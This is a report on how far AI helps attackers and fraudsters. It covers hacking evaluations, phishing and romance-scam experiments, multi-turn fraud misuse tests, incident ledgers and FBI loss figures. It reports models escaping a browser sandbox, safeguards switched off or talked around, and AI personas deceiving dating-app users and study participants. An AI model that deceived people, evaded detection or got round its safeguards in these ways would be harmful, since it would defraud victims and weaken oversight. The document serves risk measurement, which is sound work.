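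Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended company. It had automated protection on its computers, but no security team watching for intruders. AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. However, the network was small and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in.

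Other tests have used real software. The security firm Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on current products with no planted flaws. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard but none in the top difficulty category. It also found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and a mobile device. It found another in a common browser's code, though Irregular had disabled a protective layer that a real attacker would also have to get through.

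OpenAI's experts tested the model against a hardened browser with that kind of layer. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says the model escaped it and ran commands on the computer underneath. Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw did not extend to fully hardened targets, so the two assessments differ somewhat on how far the model can go.

AISI disabled the models' safeguards for the Zero Energy test, and OpenAI's results reflect the access it gives approved security users, so an ordinary user would get less help. Criminals can turn to open-weight models instead, but these have been less capable. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release its weights. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than the leading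 models at developing attacks on software flaws and at The Last Ones.

### Why a model can outperform the person using it

A chatbot's user has to describe the situation accurately, choose which advice to follow, type the commands, notice when something has failed and report the result. The longer the attack, the more likely the user is to make a mistake. Suppose a chatbot gives perfect advice at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and its user carries out each step correctly 95 per cent of the time. If a single mistake ends the attack, the user will finish only about 19 per cent of the time. With 99 per cent accuracy, the figure is about 72 per cent. Real users can often try again, which improves their chances, but a novice may not know which step went wrong.

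An AI agent does most of the trial and error in a hacking attempt. It runs a command, reads the error message and tries something else, perhaps hundreds of times, without relying on a person who might give up. As agents take over more of the steps, a novice's success rate with AI should approach the agent's own. On challenges that novices almost never complete without help, absolute uplift would then be nearly as large as the agent's success rate. Testing the model alone would therefore be a fairly good substitute for a human uplift study, at least for the part of the attack that the test covers.

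An attacker still has to get access to a capable model, choose a target and use whatever the agent obtains. A skilled attacker can also make the agent more effective. Anthropic expects that, as attacks become more autonomous, the most dangerous attackers will stand out more for the software they build around a model than for what they ask it to do. The Hack The Box result fits this, since the teams best able to direct an agent benefited most. AISI did not measure how much the Zero Energy models would help a human attacker, though it noted that a person steering them could improve the results.

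### Phishing emails

Fraud trials measure how people respond to a deception, and most stop well before anyone loses money. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving away information. They recruited 101 people, mostly through university campuses and mailing lists, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of email.

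| Email | Share of recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, adapted to get past email filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The AI system searched the web for information about each person, then wrote a profile and an email based on it. The information it found was accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases. This result was a sign of progress, because earlier studies had found that AI needed human help to match experts.

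The AI emails had a click rate 42 percentage points higher than ordinary spam, but no higher than emails written by experts. Which figure counts as uplift depends on what the attacker could achieve without AI. A fraudster who writes poorly might gain a lot, while an organised group that already employs good writers might see no change in its click rate. The comparison with experts is imprecise, because with about 25 people in each group the true difference could be more than 25 points in either direction.

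The two sets of emails also differed in how personalized they were. The experts wrote one message for their whole group of recipients, offering research work that might appeal to any student, while the AI system tailored each message to its recipient. The experts' approach worked well for 25 people at universities but would be less suitable for a large and varied list of targets.

AI's clearest advantage was saving labour. Researching a target and writing a tailored email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the automated system needed no human time and cost about four cents an email. Heiding and colleagues calculate that automation could make phishing large audiences up to 50 times as profitable. They used an economic model for this estimate because the experiment recorded only clicks. The links led to a survey, so nobody could enter a password or send money.

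### Romance scams

A romance-baiting scam takes much longer than a phishing email. Scammers contact many strangers, spend weeks or months building trust with those who respond, and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could do the trust-building.

The 22 participants thought they were in a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, one human and one an AI agent posing as human. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. To make it convincing, the researchers added delays and typos, gave it a memory of earlier days and had it start conversations. The human partners came from the lead author's university and had six hours of training based on real scammers' methods.

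Participants trusted the AI partner more than the human one (p < 0.01) and sent it between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. 46 per cent did so for the AI and 18 per cent for the human, a difference of about six people.

The trust result is better evidence than the app result. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, and they gave different reasons, so some participants may have just preferred one app. Gressel and colleagues also note that their human partners lacked the months of practice that real scammers have. The experiment shows that AI can outperform lightly trained people at keeping a stranger interested, but AI may not outperform a professional.

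Nobody in the study invested or lost anything. The participants had agreed to talk to both partners every day, so the experiment did not test whether AI could get a stranger to reply. It also left out the final stage, in which a scammer must overcome a victim's doubts about sending large sums. According to the 145 people from scam operations interviewed for the study, gangs reserve that stage for experienced staff.

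### Asking models for help with fraud

AISI tested fraud differently and reached a less alarming result. It wrote multi-step tasks for romance scams, chief executive impersonation and identity theft. The tasks represented offenders without technical skills, offenders with them, and organised groups. Some tasks spread a harmful request over a series of innocent-looking questions. AISI ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 models, using marking criteria it had developed with law-enforcement experts.

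According to the AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, 88.5 per cent of responses scored low for "actionability", meaning they contained little a criminal could use directly, and 67.5 per cent scored low on whether the model gathered relevant information better than a basic web search would. Only 5 to 7 per cent of responses looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and almost all of these came from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. Larger and newer models were not consistently more helpful.

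Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, conclude that the models give "relatively minimal uplift" through information unless the user works hard to get round their safeguards. No criminals or victims took part, so this conclusion is a judgement about the quality of responses and does not measure how often a fraud would succeed. Refusals also get low scores, so a low score can mean either that a model was unable to help or that it refused.

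These findings are compatible with the two experiments on people. AISI mainly tested whether a model would tell a criminal how to commit fraud. In the phishing and romance studies, the researchers already knew what they wanted and used AI to do the writing and chatting. Most messages in such a fraud look innocent, and a criminal may need little new information to send them. AISI's tasks also covered only text, so they do not show how much cloned voices or fake video would help.

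### How trials differ from real attacks

Test conditions inflate measured uplift when they remove an obstacle that AI would not have helped with. Making a task easier for everyone does not necessarily inflate it, since success rates with and without AI may rise by the same amount. A test can also understate uplift, usually because it leaves out something that AI makes easier or because its participants use AI badly.

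| Condition in the test | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker starts with access to the network | Inflates uplift | A real attacker must first find a way in |
| Protections are missing or out of date | Inflates uplift | A model may depend on weaknesses that a careful company would have fixed |
| The test ends at a click or an installed app | Inflates uplift | The victim or a bank may still stop the payment, and the thief must move the money |
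| Researchers switch off the model's safeguards | Inflates uplift for ordinary users | The public version may refuse |
| Safeguards stay on, but participants have little practice at evading them | Hides uplift | A determined criminal may find a way round them |
| Everyone attacks the same target | Hides uplift | A real attacker can use AI to search many targets for a weak one |

Hacking trials without live defenders can overstate or understate how much AI would help a real attacker. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that its earlier simulated networks did not penalise a model for setting off alerts, so a clumsy attack could score as well as a stealthy one. Stealth may also be improving more slowly than other skills. In Irregular's tests of evading detection, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 per cent of the time and its predecessor 51 per cent, even though the newer model was much better at finding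 flaws. Attack-only tests also leave out the help that defenders can get from AI. But they miss the attacker's advantage in speed too, since a defender who needs a day to respond may be too late to stop an agent that finishes in hours.

Time limits can also exaggerate or hide AI's effect. If AI mainly makes people faster, a short limit can make them more likely to succeed than people without it, but that advantage would disappear if everyone had another week. If the task is too hard to finish in time even with AI, as RAND's harder chains were for nearly everyone, the limit hides any benefit that would have appeared later, and criminals can spend months learning to use a model well.

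Participants in a trial also face no risk of arrest. An attacker who uses a commercial model leaves a record with the company that runs it, and some attackers may avoid AI for that reason. For others, AI may reduce the risk of arrest. Gressel and colleagues note that a scam operation run by software would be less exposed to police raids than a compound full of workers.

Some of the early gains in RAND's trial may have come from AI encouraging people to continue. A curious beginner might need that encouragement, but a professional criminal does not. Beginners who persist could add to the number of attacks even if most of their attempts fail.

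None of these trials measured how many attacks a person would attempt. In the phishing experiment, AI matched human experts' click rate and cut the cost of an email to a few cents. If criminals send ten times as many emails in response, the number of victims could rise about tenfold even if each email is no more likely to succeed.

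## What the records of AI-assisted crime show and how reporting distorts them

Trials can't show how many attacks people attempt, so that evidence has to come from records of real crime. These records show a steep rise in AI-assisted hacking since 2023 and a large rise in losses to online fraud. But a crime is recorded only if somebody notices it, and it is classed as AI-assisted only if somebody also works out that AI was used.

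### Reported AI-assisted attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents*, Daniel Miessler's public ledger, counts operations that an AI company, a security firm, a government or the press has described. It separates cases where AI only assisted a person from cases where it carried out part of the attack itself.

| Year | Reported cases | AI assisted a person | AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
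| 2024 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 67 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 98 | 79 |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 200 cases, two and a half times as many as in 2025. AI ran the whole attack on its own in 25 of the 92 cases where it did attack work.

The ledger covers more than breaking into computers. All five cases from 2023 involved a cloned voice or a faked face, for example in a sham kidnapping call and a fraudulent video call. So did at least ten of the 27 cases from 2024. The early entries are therefore largely deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video), and a count of network intrusions alone would start from an even lower base.

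Miessler rates AI use as confirmed in 146 of the 289 cases, meaning that the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator says the attackers used AI and has evidence such as recovered prompts. He rates the evidence as strong in another 110, where a credible firm or agency inferred AI use from clues such as the style of the code. In the other 33, AI use is only suspected.

Only 57 cases, or a fifth, have two or more independent publishers. This is partly to be expected, because an AI company is often the only organisation that can see what its users asked for, but it means outsiders can't check most of the entries.

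Confirmed cases have grown slightly faster than the total, so weak evidence does not explain the growth. Of the 32 cases from 2023 and 2024, 15 (47 per cent) are confirmed, compared with 131 of the 257 cases since then (51 per cent).

The way Miessler assembled the ledger may explain some of the growth. He wrote in November 2026 that he had been building it "over the last few weeks", so he filled in the earlier years afterwards. Old reports are harder to find, especially those with only a passing mention of AI. Companies also disclose cases in batches. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed five of that year's 27 cases together, all involving state-backed groups that used ChatGPT.

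### Reported losses to fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints from the American public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives total reported losses for each recent year. Fraud accounted for 85 per cent of reported losses in 2025.

| Year | Reported losses | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
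| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Losses grew faster in the two years before the release than in any year since, so the totals show no sign that AI sped up their growth. AI could still have added to losses if growth would otherwise have slowed further.

Most of the increase comes from larger losses per complaint. Complaints rose by only 27 per cent between 2020 and 2025, while the average loss went from about $5,300 to $20,700. More persuasive AI-written messages might have contributed, as might the spread of cryptocurrency investment scams, which took $7.2 billion in 2025. The FBI says organised criminals in Southeast Asia run most of these scams and force trafficked people to do the work.

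In 2025 the FBI began tagging complaints that mention AI. It tagged 22,364, or 2.2 per cent of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3 per cent of all losses. The share varies a good deal by type of crime.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | All complaints | AI-related losses | All losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 72,984 | $632 million | $8.6 billion |
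| Business email compromise | 135 | 24,768 | $30 million | $3.0 billion |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 23,159 | $19 million | $929 million |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 191,561 | $10 million | $216 million |
| Ransomware | 16 | 3,611 | $0 | $32 million |

(In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

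Victims linked $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment fraud to AI. The FBI argues that this gap demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Many probably don't, since an AI-written message looks like any other, but the gap doesn't demonstrate it, because the figures would be the same if most of these scammers had not used AI.

The tag can also include crimes committed without AI. A victim may suspect a cloned voice when the caller was a good mimic, or may mention AI only because the scam promised profits from AI trading.

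### What each kind of record misses

Provider logs give the most detail about how attackers use AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second.

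This is weaker evidence of a growing threat than it looks. Guru and colleagues selected accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to classify the techniques used, so 832 is neither the number of attackers nor the number of bans. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Their risk score adds points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score highly even if nobody was attacked. They chose this method to help defenders decide which cases deserve attention, and they say the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

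A company's logs also cover only its own models. Attack Surface AI's *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that attackers can run open-weight models on their own computers, or divide an attack among several companies so that each sees only part of it. This makes gaps in the logs hard to interpret. For example, only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Attackers may seldom use AI for that step, or they may use a different model.

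Investigators who examine a break-in can sometimes prove that AI was involved. The malware may contain instructions for contacting a model, as with LameHug, a program used in an espionage campaign against Ukraine. Occasionally they get into the attacker's server and find the prompts. More often they have to infer AI use from the code. Emily Jia of the security firm ReliaQuest lists repetitive explanatory comments and generic variable names among the signs. These clues can mislead, because some people write code like that without AI, and attackers who use AI can delete the comments. They also become less informative as AI-written code becomes more common.

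Criminal forums show which tools people sell and what users think of them. Attack Surface AI cites a study of conversations from January to July 2025 in which criminals were generally sceptical about AI's usefulness for attacks. But forum users are a poor sample, because sellers exaggerate, buyers may know little, and the most capable attackers rarely discuss their methods there.

Victims know what they lost but seldom know how the criminal worked. Companies may also leave out much of the damage. The FBI's ransomware figure normally excludes lost business, staff time and outside help, and some victims report no loss at all. This is why 3,611 ransomware complaints add up to just $32 million in reported losses.

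Security firms see many attacks, but mainly on their own customers, and they sell protection against the threats they describe. They also choose which statistics to publish. ReliaQuest found that attackers can start moving through a network in as little as four minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That figure describes an extreme case, and a firm that examines more attacks will tend to find a faster one, even if the typical attack has not become faster.

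Databases built from news coverage add further selection. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that groups news articles about the same event, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. One entry, *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026), covers Anthropic's study of the 832 accounts. The monitor thus treats a year of activity by hundreds of users as one event and dates it to the publication of a report.

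The AI Incident Database relies on submitted reports. MIT researchers used a language model to classify them and found that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share each year from 2021 to 2025. Over the same period, the share caused by AI systems performing badly fell. A category's share can grow because people submit fewer reports of something else.

### Where the 15 per cent figure comes from

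Many crimes never reach any official record. People often say that victims report only 15 per cent of cybercrime, and Attack Surface AI presents this figure as a finding of the US Department of Justice. But the department's help page, *Financial Fraud Crime Victims*, gives 15 per cent as an estimate for fraud of every kind, including fraud by telephone and post, and doesn't name a source.

The estimate that victims report 15 per cent of fraud was in use by 2017, when the journalist Brian Krebs applied it to the FBI's figures for 2016. *FBI*, a blog post by the security training company KnowBe4, quotes his reasoning that, at that rate, $1.33 billion in reported losses would imply a true total of about $9 billion.

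Better evidence came later, from a 2017 survey of Americans about personal financial fraud by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the Department of Justice. About 14 per cent of victims had told the police, according to *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Police and Security News, 2021). This supports the older figure for ordinary fraud, but the survey is too recent to be its source. The older figure may come from a 1991 telephone survey, described in *Victimization of Persons by Fraud* (Titus, Heinzelmann and Boyle, 1995), which asked victims whether they had reported what happened. If so, it was originally based on frauds such as dishonest car repairs and worthless warranties.

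Even if 15 per cent of victims complain, dividing reported losses by that share probably gives too high a total, because it assumes that people who stayed silent lost as much on average as those who complained. In 2016 the average loss per FBI complaint was about $4,450, while victims in the 2017 survey lost an average of $1,090. The comparison is rough because the FBI also counts businesses, but it makes sense that people who lose more are more likely to complain. The survey's estimate of total losses was $3.2 billion, about a third of Krebs's figure.

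None of this gives a reporting rate for AI-assisted crime. Even a low rate would not distort the trend if it stayed constant, but the trend becomes misleading when people become more willing to report or investigators get better at recognising the use of AI.

### Cases that inflated the count

One of the most widely repeated statistics about AI and crime came from a working paper that MIT's business school later withdrew. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that groups using AI carried out 80.83 per cent of recorded ransomware attacks. Two of the paper's four authors worked for the security company Safe Security.

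The claim grew stronger as it was repeated. The paper's summary said that AI "drives" 80 per cent of ransomware attacks, and Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) said that 80 per cent "are now powered by AI".

The percentage is 2,272 attacks divided by 2,811. The 2,272 are all the attacks attributed to eight groups, including LockBit (815) and RansomHub (548). Siegel and colleagues counted every attack by a group with the AI label, whether or not AI played any part in it. The labels were also doubtful. For Akira, which contributed 314 attacks, the cited source is an article predicting that the group would launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, but the attacks are from 2024.

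The denominator is also a problem. Another table in the paper lists ten "AI-associated" groups, the same eight plus Play and Medusa, and their attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. So the 80.83 per cent appears to be the eight groups' share of attacks by these ten selected groups, and it leaves out every other ransomware group.

The paper also described malware such as WannaCry, which dates from 2017, as AI-powered. Security researchers objected strongly. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that one critic, Kevin Beaumont, dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense. MIT Sloan removed the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

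Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's argument that firms responding to break-ins keep finding the same old causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. That is good evidence about how attackers get in, but weaker evidence that they don't use AI, since a gang could enter with a stolen password and still have a model write its malware. For 2024, the incident ledger lists AI use by two of the eight groups, Black Basta and FunkSec. Even if both had used AI every time, they would account for less than 10 per cent of the 2,811 attacks.

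A different kind of error occurred with PromptLock, ransomware that used an AI model. The security company ESET found samples of it, and one of the company's researchers believed that criminals were already using it. It was actually a prototype from New York University, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. The university's researchers calculated that a complete attack would cost about 70 cents in fees with a commercial model and nothing with an open-source one.

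ESET maintained that it had still found the first known AI-powered ransomware. That is a fair description of the software, and the prototype is evidence of what was technically possible, but it should not be counted as an attack.

Growth rates from security firms can mislead even when nobody has made a mistake. CrowdStrike reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89 per cent in 2025. Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, described this as a near doubling of AI-enabled attacks but did not give the number of attacks in either year. An increase from 9 attacks to 17 would produce the same percentage as one from 900 to 1,700.

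Counting by adversary also exaggerates changes. Suppose ten groups each carry out 100 attacks a year. If investigators know of two that use AI in the first year and four in the second, the count of attacks by AI-enabled groups doubles from 200 to 400, while the total stays at 1,000. The groups might have used AI in only a few of those attacks. CrowdStrike itself said attackers were mostly using AI to improve existing methods, and LameHug was not meaningfully more effective than traditional malware.

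The theft of about $6 billion from Binance in October 2026 raises the question of what counts as an AI-assisted attack. Futurism reported that Binance's investigation found the thieves had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own. He argued that it was the only new element and that the rest of the attack needed no AI. On his account, the theft shows the danger of giving AI tools access to a company's systems, but it is poor evidence that AI made the thieves more skilled. A record of all attacks involving AI would include the theft whether or not AI made the thieves more skilled.

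### How better recognition can triple a count

Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 AI-assisted attacks every year. From one year to the next, investigators get better at recognising AI and companies become more willing to publish.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacks that victims detect | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) |
| Detected attacks in which investigators recognise AI | 50 (10%) | 100 (20%) |
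| Recognised cases that somebody publishes | 20 (40%) | 60 (60%) |

Published cases triple although only the reporting has changed and neither share has more than doubled. Lower starting shares leave more room for such increases. If the public learns of 2 per cent of cases, as in the first year here, published cases could rise up to fiftyfold through changes in reporting alone.

Reporting can also hide growth, for example if attackers move to models that no company monitors.

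### How one loss can dominate a total

Dollar losses are harder to interpret than case counts, because a few victims account for so much of the total. In the 1991 survey, Titus and colleagues interviewed 1,246 adults, found an average loss of $216, and multiplied it by the adult population of 185 million to get a national total of $40 billion. One person's reported loss of $65,000 adds $52 to the average and $9.7 billion to the national estimate, almost a quarter of it. The two largest reported losses together account for about $17 billion.

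Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley made this objection to later surveys in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011). They also noted that errors in reported losses do not cancel out, because people can exaggerate a loss without limit but cannot report one below zero.

Totals based on complaints don't extrapolate one person's answer to a whole country, but a single theft can still dominate them. Binance's loss is larger than the $4.3 billion increase in the FBI's total between 2024 and 2025. Adding it to the $893 million in AI-related losses would make that figure almost eight times as large. A researcher's decision about whether one theft was "AI-related" could therefore affect the total more than all the other 22,364 complaints together.

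### How much of the rise is real

The ledger's total is on course to rise from 27 cases in 2024 to about 200 in 2026, but the total alone can't show how much of that increase comes from more attacks. If AI-assisted attacks had not become more common, the share that became public would have had to grow more than sevenfold in two years. That would be a big change, but nobody knows the starting share, and it may have been tiny. Companies also began looking much harder for AI misuse during this time.

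The cases in which AI carried out attack work itself are stronger evidence. Between 2025 and mid-November 2026, they rose about sixfold, from 13 to 79, while cases in which AI only assisted a person rose from 67 to 98. Better detection or more press interest should have raised both by about the same proportion. Reporting could explain the difference only if it had improved much more for the first kind of case than for the second.

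Reports may overrepresent attacks run by AI to some extent. These attacks make better stories, and by 2026 a phishing email written with a chatbot was hardly worth reporting. An agent may also leave more evidence than a chatbot does, such as files of instructions on the attacker's server.

The absence of such cases in 2024 is hard to explain this way. If they had been as common and as well reported then as in 2025, the ledger should contain about 13 from that year. If cases arise independently, the chance of finding none would be about two in a million. Reporting would have had to be at least four times worse in 2024 for that chance to reach even 5 per cent.

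Test results make it even more likely that the increase is real. The models of early 2024 failed most of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, so few criminals could have had AI carry out attacks for them then, however poor the reporting was.

By November 2026, Miessler had also indexed 154 open-source programs that let AI agents carry out attacks. He found that 26 attacker groups had used 14 of them in real operations, and he linked seven to confirmed breaches. The index draws partly on the same reports as the ledger, so the two are not independent. But identifying a particular program is better evidence of AI use than the style of some code.

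So attackers almost certainly started handing parts of their attacks to AI between 2024 and 2026, and the number of such attacks grew quickly. The sixfold figure is much less certain. It could be too high because these cases attract attention, or too low because attackers who run their own models are hard to observe. It also doesn't show how much harm resulted, because the ledger includes failed attempts.

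The fraud records show that reported losses have risen a great deal and that criminals use AI in some of the scams, but a single year of AI-tagged complaints can't show a trend. The next year's figure may not help much either, because people who have heard about voice cloning will be quicker to mention AI. Investigators could measure the trend more reliably by checking a random sample of complaints each year for signs of AI, using the same criteria every time.

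## Steps that AI does not make easier: money, materials, access and organisation

A crime usually takes several steps, and AI may help with only some of them. A thief who has stolen a password must still get the money out of the account. Someone with a plan for a biological weapon still needs materials, a place to work and usually colleagues. A common explanation for the gap between test results and real harm is that steps like these are bottlenecks, so making the other steps easier barely changes the total harm. Whether this is true depends on how the difficult step limits the crime.

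### Low probabilities and fixed capacities

The hardest step in a crime is not necessarily a bottleneck. Suppose thieves try to break into 10,000 bank accounts a year. They get into 10 per cent of them, and cash out (end up with money they can spend) from 5 per cent of those.

> 10,000 × 10% × 5% = 50 completed thefts

If AI raises the break-in rate to 30 per cent, the result is 150. Cashing out is still the weak link, yet completed thefts have tripled. They would also triple if only 0.1 per cent of break-ins led to money, because one completed theft would become three. In general, if a crime has *n* steps and the success rate of each stays the same when the others change, then

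> overall success rate = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

and tripling any one rate triples the product.

A step with a low chance of success reduces absolute uplift. In this example, AI adds 100 thefts per 10,000 attempts when the chance of cashing out is 5 per cent, but only two when it is 0.1 per cent. The step least likely to succeed also has the most room for improvement. Starting from the original figures, completed thefts would rise 10-fold if every break-in succeeded and 20-fold if every attempt to cash out did.

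Uplift vanishes only when a step has a fixed capacity and is already full. Suppose thieves share a pool of helpers who move the money, and the helpers can handle 50 thefts a year. Then

> completed thefts = min(successful break-ins, thefts the helpers can cash out)

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Without AI that is the smaller of 1,000 and 50. With AI it is the smaller of 3,000 and 50, so the total doesn't change.

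Before AI arrives, an investigator who knows only that 50 of 1,000 break-ins paid off can't tell whether each thief had a 5 per cent chance or the helpers had time for only 50. If break-ins then triple, the share that pays off stays at 5 per cent if each thief's chance is fixed, but falls to 1.7 per cent if the helpers can still handle only 50.

| What limits cashing out | Completed thefts before AI | Completed thefts after AI triples break-ins |
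|---|---|---|
| Every break-in has a 5% chance | 50 | 150 |
| The extra break-ins have only a 2.5% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Helpers can handle 50 thefts | 50 | 50 |
| Helpers can handle 50 thefts at first and 100 later | 50 | 100 |
| Helpers can handle 2,000 thefts | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The second row accounts for newcomers who can break in with AI's help but lack criminal contacts. In the last row, capacity is limited but not fully used, so AI doubles the total before the limit applies.

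Losses can rise even if thieves cannot empty any more accounts than before. If they can empty only 50, having 3,000 to choose from instead of 1,000 lets them pick those with larger balances.

### Stolen passwords and scarce money mules

Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that online bank theft had a capacity limit of this kind. They start from an American rule that limits a consumer's liability for a fraudulent electronic transfer to $50. Most banks refund the full amount.

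Florêncio and Herley conclude that banks must be able to reverse a transfer that needs only a password, so a thief who has the password can see the money but can't keep it. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without a trace, any customer could send their own savings to a secret second account, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks that offered refunds could not survive this.

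Thieves get round this with money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on, often believing they have a real job. In one worked example, a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100 by irreversible transfer. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who therefore loses the $8,100 that the thief gained.

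Stolen bank passwords far outnumbered the mules available to move the money. Florêncio and Herley cite a Cisco estimate that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every mule. They also cite a single network of infected computers that collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, or about 303,000 a year. Most mules handled only one transfer, so emptying all those accounts would have taken some 300,000 mules. If the supply of mules limits how many accounts can be emptied, then reducing password theft may not reduce the harm. By the same reasoning, using AI to steal more passwords may not increase it.

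The evidence that banks reverse fraudulent transfers is fairly strong. In five thefts from organisations that Florêncio and Herley list, banks blocked or recovered about $4.0 million of $5.0 million, although these cases came from news reports and may not be typical. The evidence from the price of stolen logins is weaker. Sellers offered them for 5 per cent of the account balance or less, which suggests that emptying the account was the valuable part of the work. But Florêncio and Herley also describe these markets as full of cheats, so logins may have been cheap because many were fake.

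*On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) reports a different objection from the journalist Brian Krebs, who pointed out that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which the refund rules do not protect. This changes who bears the loss, but a thief who robs a business still needs somebody to move the money.

A more serious weakness is that the number of mules may not be fixed, because higher pay could attract more of them. The thief in the example could triple the commission to $2,700 and still keep $6,300. If better pay does attract more mules, a large increase in stolen passwords will still lead to more completed thefts, though thefts will increase by less than passwords do.

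### Laundering as a service

Much of today's fraud avoids the obstacle that Florêncio and Herley described. The American refund rule covers transfers the customer did not authorise, but victims of investment scams send the money themselves. Many send it as cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse those transfers.

Criminals can also hire professionals to hide the proceeds. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports an estimate by the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it. These networks had grown within a few years from a handful of active wallets (accounts for holding cryptocurrency) to nearly 1,800.

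Such growth is hard to reconcile with a fixed laundering capacity, but the size of that capacity is very uncertain. The Senate Banking Committee's *Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets* cites both Chainalysis's figure, equivalent to about $44 million a day, and a rival firm's estimate that the same networks processed over $100 billion. Neither total shows whether the launderers could have handled more. Their fees would be a better guide, because rising fees would suggest a shortage of launderers and falling fees would suggest a surplus.

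Controls on these flows have had gaps. In May 2025, American authorities named Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company, as a primary money-laundering concern. Two months later, Huione was still sending about $1 million a day to customer accounts at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to an investigation by ICIJ, an international network of journalists.

The theft from Binance in October 2026 produced far more money than one crime usually does. At $44 million a day, the Chinese-language networks would need more than four months to launder $6 billion, even if they took no other business. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the thieves spent days moving and swapping the money in thousands of seemingly automated transactions. Less than four weeks after the theft, American agencies had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion,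 according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026).

The difficulty of moving money may have cost the thieves nearly half of what they took, but roughly $3 billion was still missing. The automated transactions suggest that moving money no longer depends entirely on people, though ordinary software can swap currencies without AI.

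### A dating-app network with hired humans

A fraud that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 shows in unusual detail how a criminal business divides work between AI and people. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at users in the United States and advertised the people on them as real. In two weeks in April, over 4,700 invented personas run by Claude talked to at least 25,000 people. Users bought in-app coins to keep matching and messaging.

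| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Building the apps | The studio's staff, using Claude |
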